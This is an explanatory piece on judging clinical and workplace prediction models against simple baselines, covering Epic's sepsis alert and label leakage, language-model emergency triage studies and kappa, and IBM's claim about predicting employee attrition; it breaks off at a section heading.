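In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They studied 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, of which 2,552, or 6.6%, involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's own cut-off of 6, the model generated alerts on 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they rechecked a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

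The status quo baseline here is how clinicians perform, and the study's figures allow a rough comparison. The researchers counted antibiotics as timely if a patient got them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. The alert flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway. The rest of this table comes from subtraction, and figures that depend on the rounded 60% are approximate.

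| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,685 | 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about 66% of patients with sepsis in time, while the alert flagged 33%. The alert flagged only 21% of the patients whom clinicians did not treat in time, compared with 39% of those they did. The hospital would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 stays to reach the 183 flagged patients who were not treated in time, or about 38 stays for each patient.

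Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation for Epic's higher figure. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognize as having sepsis, and when. Singh thought Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis and its timing differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong.

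Epic disputed the study. It told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said that a cut-off of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. That is a reasonable point about the number of alerts, but a higher cut-off would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the cut-off. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes another of Epic's arguments, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed", the same 183 as in the table.

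Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, tested the Epic model at a higher cut-off on 60,507 admissions. They compared it with three simple baselines, SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA, which are checklists that doctors can score by hand or from routine tests. The shortest, qSOFA, uses only confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure. At a cut-off of 8, the Epic model had better balanced accuracy than all three checklists, but its warning came later than those of SIRS and SOFA. EHRIntelligence reports that at cut-offs of 8 to 10, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the cut-off.

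### Counting only scores from before the first order

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance depended on what clinicians had already done. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. A patient counted as having sepsis once the record met criteria from either of two federal health agencies. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a lab search for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which measures a substance that builds up when organs are short of oxygen), suggesting that they suspected sepsis.

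For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time and treated 6 or more as an alert. The first test included every score up to discharge, even those produced after the patient had sepsis. The second included only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, which is the usual way to test such a model. The strictest test also left out scores produced after the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis. The accuracy column is calculated from the other figures and is approximate.

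| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 79% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 76% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 78% |
| "Never sepsis" | 0.50 | 0% | none | 95% |

In the strictest test, the PPV equaled the base rate, so flagged patients were no more likely to develop sepsis than unflagged ones. The AUROC was slightly worse than chance.

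The score can reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raised the score. When the antibiotic order comes first, the patient's results typically meet the official criteria about an hour later. A researcher who counts every score up to that point credits the model with a prediction the doctor had already made. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

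The AUROC was 0.61 when the researchers excluded only scores recorded after an order for fluids, and 0.53 when they excluded only those recorded after a blood culture. Kamran and colleagues note that clinicians may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Other research also shows that doctors' orders are very informative. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as demographics and first-day charges. These models had no test results but predicted deaths in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full medical record.

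Besides leakage, the drop may reflect having less information earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 lab and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Before the criteria were met, it had an AUROC of 0.60, almost the same as the Epic model's 0.62. Before the first order, its AUROC was 0.51 and the Epic model's was 0.47. The simple model's AUROC fell by 0.09 even though it used no orders, so more than half of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may come from having less and earlier data. The remaining 0.06 is a rough measure of how much the Epic model relied on clinicians' orders.

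The comparison model's results also show how hard the task is. Before anyone had acted, neither model ranked patients much better than chance. But Kamran and colleagues weren't trying to build the best possible model, and another might have performed better on the same data.

### Accuracy when the outcome is rare

The university's press release said the model could identify a high-risk patient correctly "87% of the time". That figure is the AUROC of 0.87, which some readers probably mistook for accuracy. In the most favorable test, the alert caught 79% of 3,766 sepsis cases, or about 2,975, and missed about 790. The cases it caught made up 16% of all alerts, so there were about 18,600 alerts, of which about 15,600 were false. Together, the false alerts and missed cases come to about 16,400 errors in 77,582 stays, for an accuracy of 79%. Predicting "no sepsis" for every stay would make 3,766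 errors, for an accuracy of 95%.

The alert is therefore 16 points less accurate than the majority-class baseline of always predicting "no sepsis", even when the test includes scores from after the diagnosis. The result is similar in the 2021 study, where the alert is 80% accurate and the baseline is 93% accurate. If accuracy were the only measure, a hospital would do better without the alert.

Accuracy counts every error equally. But a false alarm may take a few minutes of a nurse's time or lead to an unnecessary dose of antibiotics, while a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. In the most favorable test, the alert produced about five false alarms for each correct one. If catching a case in time is worth more than five needless checks, the alert does more good than having no alert. A measure called net benefit accounts for this trade-off.

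The first version looks useless because of the drop in the other columns, which accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy stays between 76% and 79% in all three tests, while the model goes from ranking patients well to ranking them at random. Before the first order, the alert flagged about 19% of stays and caught 20% of the sepsis cases. Checking a random 19% of patients would have caught about 19% of the cases.

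The measures that matter to a hospital are a model's sensitivity and PPV before clinicians suspect sepsis, how much earlier the alert comes, and whether patients get treatment sooner because of it. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable balance between catching cases and tiring staff with false alarms. The Epic model was far below that in every test. Some hospitals may accept a lower PPV, but at 5% staff would check 20 patients to find one with sepsis.

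### Eleven sites, one average

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the published tests of Epic's prediction tools. For the sepsis model, they found three studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 patient records, with an average AUROC of 0.65 and a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83, and the best of the 11 sites had an AUROC of 0.72.

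The average is probably still a little too high. For Kamran's study, the review used the 0.62 from before patients met the sepsis criteria, so the scores could still reflect clinicians' suspicion. The average also includes both Michigan studies, which share some patients, since the first study's dates fall within the second's.

At the other nine sites, all in one hospital network, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at two where the rate was below 5%. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other problems.

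In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. It pointed to a 2026 study of its current sepsis model at four health systems, and said it already advises customers to test and adapt models locally. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had the new one.

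### The second version

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, the method that did well in the recidivism contest. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients. The study Epic mentioned, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems right after each adopted the new version. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's cut-off so the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

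| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86% | 93% | 95% |
| Accuracy of "never sepsis" | 96% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

The alert is still less accurate at every site than always predicting no sepsis, but its AUROC now falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers exclude scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. Version 2 also performed better than version 1 on the same patients at every site.

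The number of alerts is still a problem, since 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. If staff check for sepsis in the next 12 hours after each alert, they must handle 21 to 35 alerts per case. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one that works in one system may be badly wrong in another. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

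Some of the high AUROCs reflect easy cases, because a model can raise its AUROC a lot by ranking patients with minor injuries below patients in intensive care. These encounters include people who went to the emergency department and soon went home, and MetroHealth's median visit lasted about five hours. Even version 1 had an AUROC of up to 0.84 on these encounters, well above the best site in Patel's review. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients the emergency department admitted to the hospital, 10% of whom had sepsis.

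At Mass General Brigham the model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence what doctors ordered. In the four-system study the alerts were live, which may have made the model look more accurate by prompting the orders that define a case. Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. Excluding scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the definition of sepsis that the model had learned, but excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which reflects PPV, rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed too.

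Results also depend on whether researchers score patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, using version 2 without local training. With one result per hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The average AUROC fell to 0.53 when they also muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as hospitals often do to spare their staff. An early false alarm could silence the alert while the patient was getting sicker.

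False alarms aren't limited to Epic. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a Duke University model in four emergency departments and found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all cut-offs, was only 0.18 to 0.25.

### Cases that no one treated

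Clinicians' decisions also help determine who counts as having sepsis. The four-system study's definition, Sepsis-3, requires a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics, as well as signs of organ damage. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis the staff never recognize, the study counts a false alarm. These tests can therefore show whether an alert came before clinicians recognized sepsis, but not whether it found cases they would have missed altogether, where it could help most.

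How early an alert is depends on the official onset time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In three of the four systems, the median alert from version 2 came 1.9 to 7.3 hours before that onset, so many of those alerts might come no sooner than a careful doctor's decision. However, clinicians reading a written case may be more alert than those on a busy ward.

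### What happens when staff see the alerts

The most direct way to compare an alert with the status quo is to show it to some clinicians and hide it from others. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that later took part in the four-system study, did this in its emergency department. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, staff saw the alerts for 285 of the 598 patients in the final analysis but not for the other 313. Patients whose alerts staff saw got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of the hospital.

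The trial came out before version 2, so it tested the model that had done no better than chance in Michigan's strictest test. Its result may differ because emergency patients are easier to assess than people already in the hospital, or because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still prompt a busy team to give the antibiotics. But the trial covered one emergency department with fewer than 600 patients, and its result may not carry over to hospital wards.

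After Kamran's study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that hospitals using the same model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without using more antibiotics overall. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Hospitals introduce alerts alongside training and new routines, so a drop in deaths after a launch may have other causes. Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths or treatment times for version 2, and they call for research on whether it saves lives.

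## Language models that sort emergency patients by urgency

Triage, the quick sorting of emergency patients by urgency, has no later test comparable to the lab results and signs of organ damage that researchers can use to check a sepsis alert. Most studies of AI triage compare the model's rating with the one hospital staff gave, which is the decision the model would support or replace.

Many hospitals sort patients into five levels, with 1 the most urgent. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) gives Hong Kong's target waiting times as 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes for levels 1 to 5. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* describes the steps of the Emergency Severity Index, which many US and German hospitals use. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving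 procedure gets level 1, and one who is confused, in severe pain or otherwise at high risk gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many "resources" the patient will need, such as lab tests, a scan or drugs through a drip. Patients who need none get level 5, those who need one get level 4, and those who need two or more get level 3. The nurse then checks the vital signs of level 3 patients and considers moving them up to level 2 if, for example, their heart rate is above 100.

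These rules put most patients in the middle. Levels 1 and 2 are for patients with signs of danger, and level 5 is for those who need little more than an examination. *Motives of patients presenting independently at the emergency department* covers 660 people who came to a German emergency department on their own. Staff rated nobody level 1, 16.5% level 2, 57% level 3, 21.5% level 4 and 5% level 5. Giving everyone level 3 would have matched the staff's ratings 57% of the time. The mix varies between hospitals. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of 1,505 children, the most common level was 5, with 38% of the patients.

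### Kappa and its baseline

Triage researchers usually also report *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance. It compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if someone shuffled one rater's ratings among the patients:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than shuffling gives 0. The formula is the one for the share of error removed, with shuffled ratings as the baseline.

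Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, but rating a level 1 patient as level 5 is much worse than rating a level 3 patient as level 4. *Quadratic weighting* therefore penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels, so a difference of one level gets a penalty of 1, two levels a penalty of 4 and four levels a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed total penalty divided by the total expected after shuffling.

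In this invented example, a nurse and a model rate 100 patients.

| | Model: level 2 | Model: level 3 | Model: level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: level 2 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Nurse: level 3 | 16 | 32 | 12 | 60 |
| Nurse: level 4 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 44 | 26 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 14 + 32 + 14 = 60 of the 100 patients. If their ratings were shuffled, they would on average both choose level 2 for 20 × 30 / 100 = 6 patients, level 3 for 26.4 and level 4 for 5.2, a total of 37.6. Kappa is therefore (60 − 37.6) / (100 − 37.6), or 0.36. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement, here by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. All 40 disagreements are one level apart, so the observed penalty is 40. Shuffling would give an average penalty of 96, so weighted kappa is 1 − 40/96, or 0.58.

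A rule that gives all 100 patients level 3 also matches the nurse's rating for 60 of them. Shuffling 100 identical ratings doesn't change them, so the expected agreement is also 60 and kappa is 0. The observed and expected penalties are both 40, so weighted kappa is 0 too. Both scores are 0 for any constant guess, even one that is right 95% of the time.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) tested three models at a hospital in Lille, France. In a side analysis, the models predicted where patients went after the emergency department, on a scale from home to intensive care. One model was within one step of the right answer for 98.5% of patients, but it was exactly right for only 2.7%, and its kappa was 0. A model would get these scores if it put every patient in the same category, one step away from the most common one.

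Kappa also has a weakness as a guide to whether a model is worth using. The model in the table and the "everyone level 3" rule make the same number of errors, all of the same size, yet their weighted kappas are 0.58 and 0. The model does distinguish between patients, since it finds 14 of the 20 most urgent and the rule finds none. But kappa compares the model's ratings with the same ratings shuffled among the patients, which are often easier to beat than the majority-class baseline. Readers need kappa, exact agreement and the score from assigning every patient the most common level.

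### Five designs

In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (2024), Williams, Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of patient histories from a San Francisco hospital and asked which patient was more urgent. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (2026), Benning, Hirsch and colleagues asked models to assign an urgency level to every adult who walked into a German emergency department over about five months. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues did the same for patients of all ages at a Greek hospital. The table also includes the Lille study's main analysis and Wong and Wong's test of a system in Hong Kong. The scores for always giving the most common answer are calculated from the published counts.

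| Study | Test cases | Who set the correct answer | Best model's accuracy | Score of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 10,000 pairs | Triage staff | 89% | 50% (coin toss) |
| Benning and colleagues | 16,107 patients | Nurses | Weighted kappa of 0.75 | Mix of levels not in the abstract |
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 patients | Physicians on duty | 59.4% | Mix of levels not given |
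| Lansiaux | 657 patients | Three senior physicians | 90.0% | 53.9% |
| Wong and Wong | 236 patients | Senior nurses | 80.2% | 41.5% |

None of the five sets the commonest-answer score beside its headline result.

### Pairs of patients

In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-4 picked the more urgent of two patients 89% of the time. The two patients always had different urgency levels, so the figure is related to the AUROC, with 50% as chance. It does not measure how often GPT-4 assigned a patient the correct level.

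Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of patients for each of the ten possible combinations of urgency levels. GPT-4 got nearly all the pairs with one patient at level 1 and one at level 5 right, but such pairs are rare in real life. It got only 75% right when the levels were 2 and 3, and 68% when they were 4 and 5. As with the balanced court cases, the test gave easy and rare comparisons more weight than they have in practice. When the researchers reweighted the results to match the hospital's real mix of patients, accuracy fell to 83%, which is still only about a third as many errors as a coin toss would make.

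The reweighting still leaves out pairs with equal levels. With the German walk-in mix above, about 40% of randomly chosen pairs would have the same level. The test therefore doesn't show a hospital which of two level 3 patients to see first. The histories also came from notes that doctors wrote after triage, so they may contain facts that the triage nurse didn't have, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

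Unlike most studies, this one compared the model with a human. On 500 of the pairs, a doctor who read the same histories was right 86% of the time and GPT-4 88%, a difference well within chance. The doctor was Williams, the lead author, who had two years of general postgraduate training and wasn't an emergency specialist.

Researchers who write their own test cases also choose the base rate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models averaged 89.1% on 50 written cases with three possible answers. Half the cases were emergencies, so always answering "emergency" would have scored 50%.

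### Every patient who walks in

Benning and colleagues avoided these problems by including consecutive patients. With the nurse's level as the correct answer, the 16 models had weighted kappas from 0.18 to 0.75, so all of them did better than a constant guess on this measure. These kappas don't show whether the models matched the nurses more often than a rule that assigns every patient level 3, which would have been right 57% of the time at the other German hospital.

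Only one approach got above moderate agreement, and it differed from the others in how researchers prompted the model. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, a file of instructions that matches the study's design, describes a stepwise method of this kind. A program asks OpenAI's GPT-5.1 one question from the index at a time, such as whether the patient needs a life-saving procedure, and ordinary code turns the answers into an urgency level. Benning and colleagues concluded that this kind of prompting seemed to matter more than the choice of model. When they repeated the questions, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. The models' stated confidence was off by 10 to 36 percentage points on average, and was usually too high.

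The Greek results show how far kappa and exact agreement can diverge. These are four of the seven models that Nedos and colleagues tested.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same kappa, but DeepSeek's rate of exact agreement with the physicians' urgency level was 16 percentage points higher. GPT-5 Instant had the lowest kappa of the seven models but exactly matched the physicians' level more often than Qwen did.

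If the Greek hospital had the same mix as the German walk-ins, assigning every patient level 3 would have beaten six of the seven models on exact agreement and come within about two points of DeepSeek. The real mix may be quite different, because the Greek data includes children and isn't limited to walk-ins. The number of Greek patients at each of the five levels would be enough to check this. DeepSeek's lead also depends on how answers in an unusable format are counted. Nedos and colleagues excluded them, and DeepSeek had the most, 9.6%. Counting them as wrong would lower its exact agreement to about 54%.

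Comparing kappas between hospitals is also risky. In Hong Kong, an earlier DeepSeek model without extra help had a weighted kappa of 0.80 with only 54.2% exact agreement. This is probably partly because Wong and Wong deliberately included more patients from the rarest levels, so nearly 20% of their patients were at level 1 or 2. When the correct levels are more spread out, shuffled ratings produce larger penalties, so a model that gets the broad order right earns a higher kappa.

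### Ninety percent in Lille

Lansiaux reports 90.0% exact agreement for the best of the three Lille models, which combined a French language model with boosted trees. Three senior physicians had set the correct levels without seeing the nurse's rating. Assigning every patient the most common level, "urgent, noninvasive", would have been right for 354 of the 657 patients, or 53.9%. On these figures, the model made 78% fewer errors than that rule would have.

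But the model learned from 526 of those 657 patients, and it got all of them right. On the other 131, its accuracy was about 50%. Combining the two groups gives 90.0%, which matches the headline figure. The paper describes its results as validation results, but its analysis of the most urgent patients covers 90 people at levels 1 and 2, and the validation group had only 19 at those levels. So the 90.0% almost certainly includes the training patients.

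Always choosing the most common urgency level would have been right for 54.2% of the unseen patients, about four percentage points better than the model. The published abstract discloses the low validation accuracy and calls it overfitting, meaning that the model memorized its training cases. An earlier version, *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (Lansiaux, Chazard and colleagues, 2025), had the same headline results, but its abstract didn't mention the problem.

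The data could not support a strong claim about dangerous mistakes. Only four patients were at level 1, and three of them were in the training group. The 657 patients made up 0.9% of the department's visits, and fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded them, probably when the department was calmer.

The study also claims that the model beat the nurses, who matched the physicians' levels only 30.3% of the time. The paper's figures for the nurses conflict. Its results table puts them within one level of the physicians for 49.8% of patients. Elsewhere the paper counts only 47 patients for whom they differed by more than one level, which would put them within one level for 92.8%. If that count is right, the table is wrong, so 30.3% is not a reliable baseline.

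### The nurse as label and as status quo

A more basic limit of scoring models by their agreement with nurses is that nurses score 100% by definition, so a model can at best tie with them. A model's rating counts as an error even when it is correct and the nurse's is wrong.

A model that agrees with nurses on 80% of patients could be much more accurate than the nurses or much less. Suppose the nurses choose the right urgency level for 80 of 100 patients, and the model agrees with them on 80 of the 100. The model could be right about all 100 if it agrees on exactly the patients the nurses got right and corrects the other 20, or about only 60 if it repeats all 20 of the nurses' mistakes and adds 20 of its own.

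In *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026) compared ChatGPT with routine triage for 1,960 visits to a Turkish hospital. They found 71.3% exact agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.82. They treat routine triage as a working comparison and warn that their figures don't measure accuracy or safety. When ChatGPT and the staff differed, ChatGPT chose the more urgent level about twice as often as the less urgent one. That could be excessive caution or better judgment, and the data can't show which.

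If experts rate the patients again without seeing the original rating, a model can beat the nurses. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* uses both kinds of label and warns that the nurses' first assessments in a large US hospital database are error-prone. But experts also disagree with each other. In Lille, the three physicians initially differed on 155 of the 657 patients (23.6%). They also had the full transcript and as much time as they wanted, so their ratings are a demanding standard for a nurse who has a few minutes.

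### What happened to the patients

Researchers can instead check ratings against what happened later, such as whether the hospital admitted the patient. The nurse's level predicts admission only loosely. *Combining a Modified Emergency Severity Index Score with Chief Complaints* covers 38,357 people who walked into two German emergency departments in 2024. Doctors sent home 33.3% of those at level 1, 53.9% at level 2, 66.5% at level 3, 79.0% at level 4 and 89.8% at level 5. More than half of the patients at every level except the first went home, so the most accurate forecast based on the level alone would predict admission only for level 1.

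Base rates also matter when predicting admission. In the study of 1,505 children, the hospital admitted only 64, so predicting that every child would go home was right 95.7% of the time. Predicting admission for every child at level 2 and discharge for the rest would have caught 60 of the 64 admissions but wrongly flagged 69 children who went home. That rule makes 73 errors, compared with 64 for predicting that everyone goes home, so it is slightly less accurate but far more useful to a ward that needs to prepare beds.

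Nedos and colleagues also asked their models to predict admission. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a sensitivity of about 75%, a specificity of about 76% and a kappa of about 0.46. These figures imply that physicians admitted roughly 30% of patients, so always predicting "not admitted" would have been right about 70% of the time, compared with about 76% for Claude. GPT-5 Instant caught fewer than a quarter of the admissions and was probably less accurate than always predicting "not admitted".

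Admission is still a human decision, and it depends on more than urgency. A patient in severe pain may need treatment immediately and go home an hour later. An elderly patient with a mild infection may stay because nobody can look after them at home.

Wong and Wong used a broader outcome and compared the AI with the nurses who had done the triage. Their system looks up relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases, then prompts DeepSeek-V3 to choose a level based on them. Against the senior nurses' consensus, it was 80.2% accurate, compared with 54.2% for the same model without the lookups and 41.5% for always choosing the most common level. The full system made about 66% fewer errors than always choosing the most common level, and the model without lookups made about 22% fewer.

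For 226 of the patients, the researchers also knew what happened next. They counted 130 as high-risk, for example because the patient had needed emergency surgery, drugs through a drip or a hospital bed. They then checked which raters had given these patients a level of 1, 2 or 3, the ratings that kept them out of the slow queue.

| | High-risk patients kept out of the slow queue (of 130) | Low-risk patients put in it (of 96) | Correct overall |
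|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 117 | 78 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 122 | 66 | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with lookups | 124 | 77 | 88.9% |

The system caught seven more high-risk patients than the nurses, a statistically significant difference, and raised one more false alarm. Overall, it made about 19% fewer errors than the nurses, who were the status quo baseline. DeepSeek on its own also caught more high-risk patients than the nurses, but it sent so many low-risk patients ahead of others that it was less accurate overall.

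This is better evidence than any agreement score, but it rests on 226 patients at one hospital. All three gave each of the 13 most severe cases level 1 or 2, and the nurses raised the fewest false alarms in doing so. On a combined score that weighted dangerous mistakes more heavily, the system's lead over the nurses could easily be due to chance. The system also looked up past cases from 2024, which would not have existed when the test patients arrived in 2023.

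The system also worked from the triage nurses' notes, including their descriptions of the patient's condition, so it served as a second check on the nurses' work. Wong and Wong propose using it that way, to flag ratings that look too low. A test on old records can't measure whether nurses would change the right ratings in response and leave the others alone.

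## Predicting who will do well in a job and who will leave it

An employer can check a forecast that an employee will quit by seeing whether the employee leaves. Forecasts of how well applicants would do in the job are harder to check, because nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done.

The best-known claim about quitting came from Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, who said in April 2019 that IBM could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months (Arkansas Online, *IBM predicts who's about to quit*, 2019). IBM used the tool on its own workforce of about 350,000 and sold it to clients. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s ‘predictive attrition program’ can identify employees about to quit* reports that Rometty also credited the tool with saving $300 million.

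The Arkansas Online article doesn't give the share of staff who left, the cases IBM tested the tool on, or the measure behind the 95%. *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing HR Soon?*, an opinion piece from Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business, notes that IBM made the claim without revealing the algorithms. Brian Kropp of Gartner, a research firm with IBM as a client, told reporters that the accuracy of such systems was "still somewhat unknown" but that they beat "a manager guessing". Managers' guesses are the status quo baseline, and the Arkansas Online article has no figures for them.

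### What "everyone stays" would score

The majority-class baseline here is "everyone stays", and its score depends on how often people leave and how far ahead the forecast looks. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, cite an estimate that average turnover in the US is 19% a year. If people leave at a steady rate, the share still in their jobs after m months is (1 − annual rate)^(m/12). This is the accuracy of "everyone stays" at that rate and at two others:

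| Share who leave in a year | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| 19% | 98.3% | 94.9% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 91.5% | 83.7% | 70.0% |

If about 10% of IBM's staff left each year, a rule predicting that everyone would stay for the next six months was as accurate as the tool. If 19% left, the rule was 90% accurate and the tool made half as many errors. The length of the forecast matters as much as the turnover rate, since at 19% a year the rule is 95% accurate over three months.

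Rometty may also have meant something other than accuracy by 95%. Suppose 35,000 of IBM's 350,000 employees were going to leave within six months. A tool with 95% accuracy would make 17,500 errors, and if none were false alarms, it would miss half of the leavers. If 95% was the tool's sensitivity, it caught 33,250 leavers but might also have flagged any number of stayers. If 95% was its PPV, nearly everyone it flagged left, but it might have flagged only a few hundred people.

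IBM's use of the tool makes its accuracy harder to measure. The system flagged a software engineer whose former classmates had earned promotions faster. IBM gave her more mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. Her case could count as a success or a false alarm, because nobody can know whether she would have quit otherwise. A company could measure accuracy by hiding the flags from managers for a random share of staff and waiting to see who left. IBM might have had a partial check, because flagged people with less valuable skills did not necessarily get the same attention.

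There may also be a limit on how well any tool can predict who will quit. The Fisher College piece describes a theory that people usually decide to quit after an unexpected event, such as losing a promotion to a colleague. A tool's data can't include an event that hasn't happened yet.

### IBM's practice dataset

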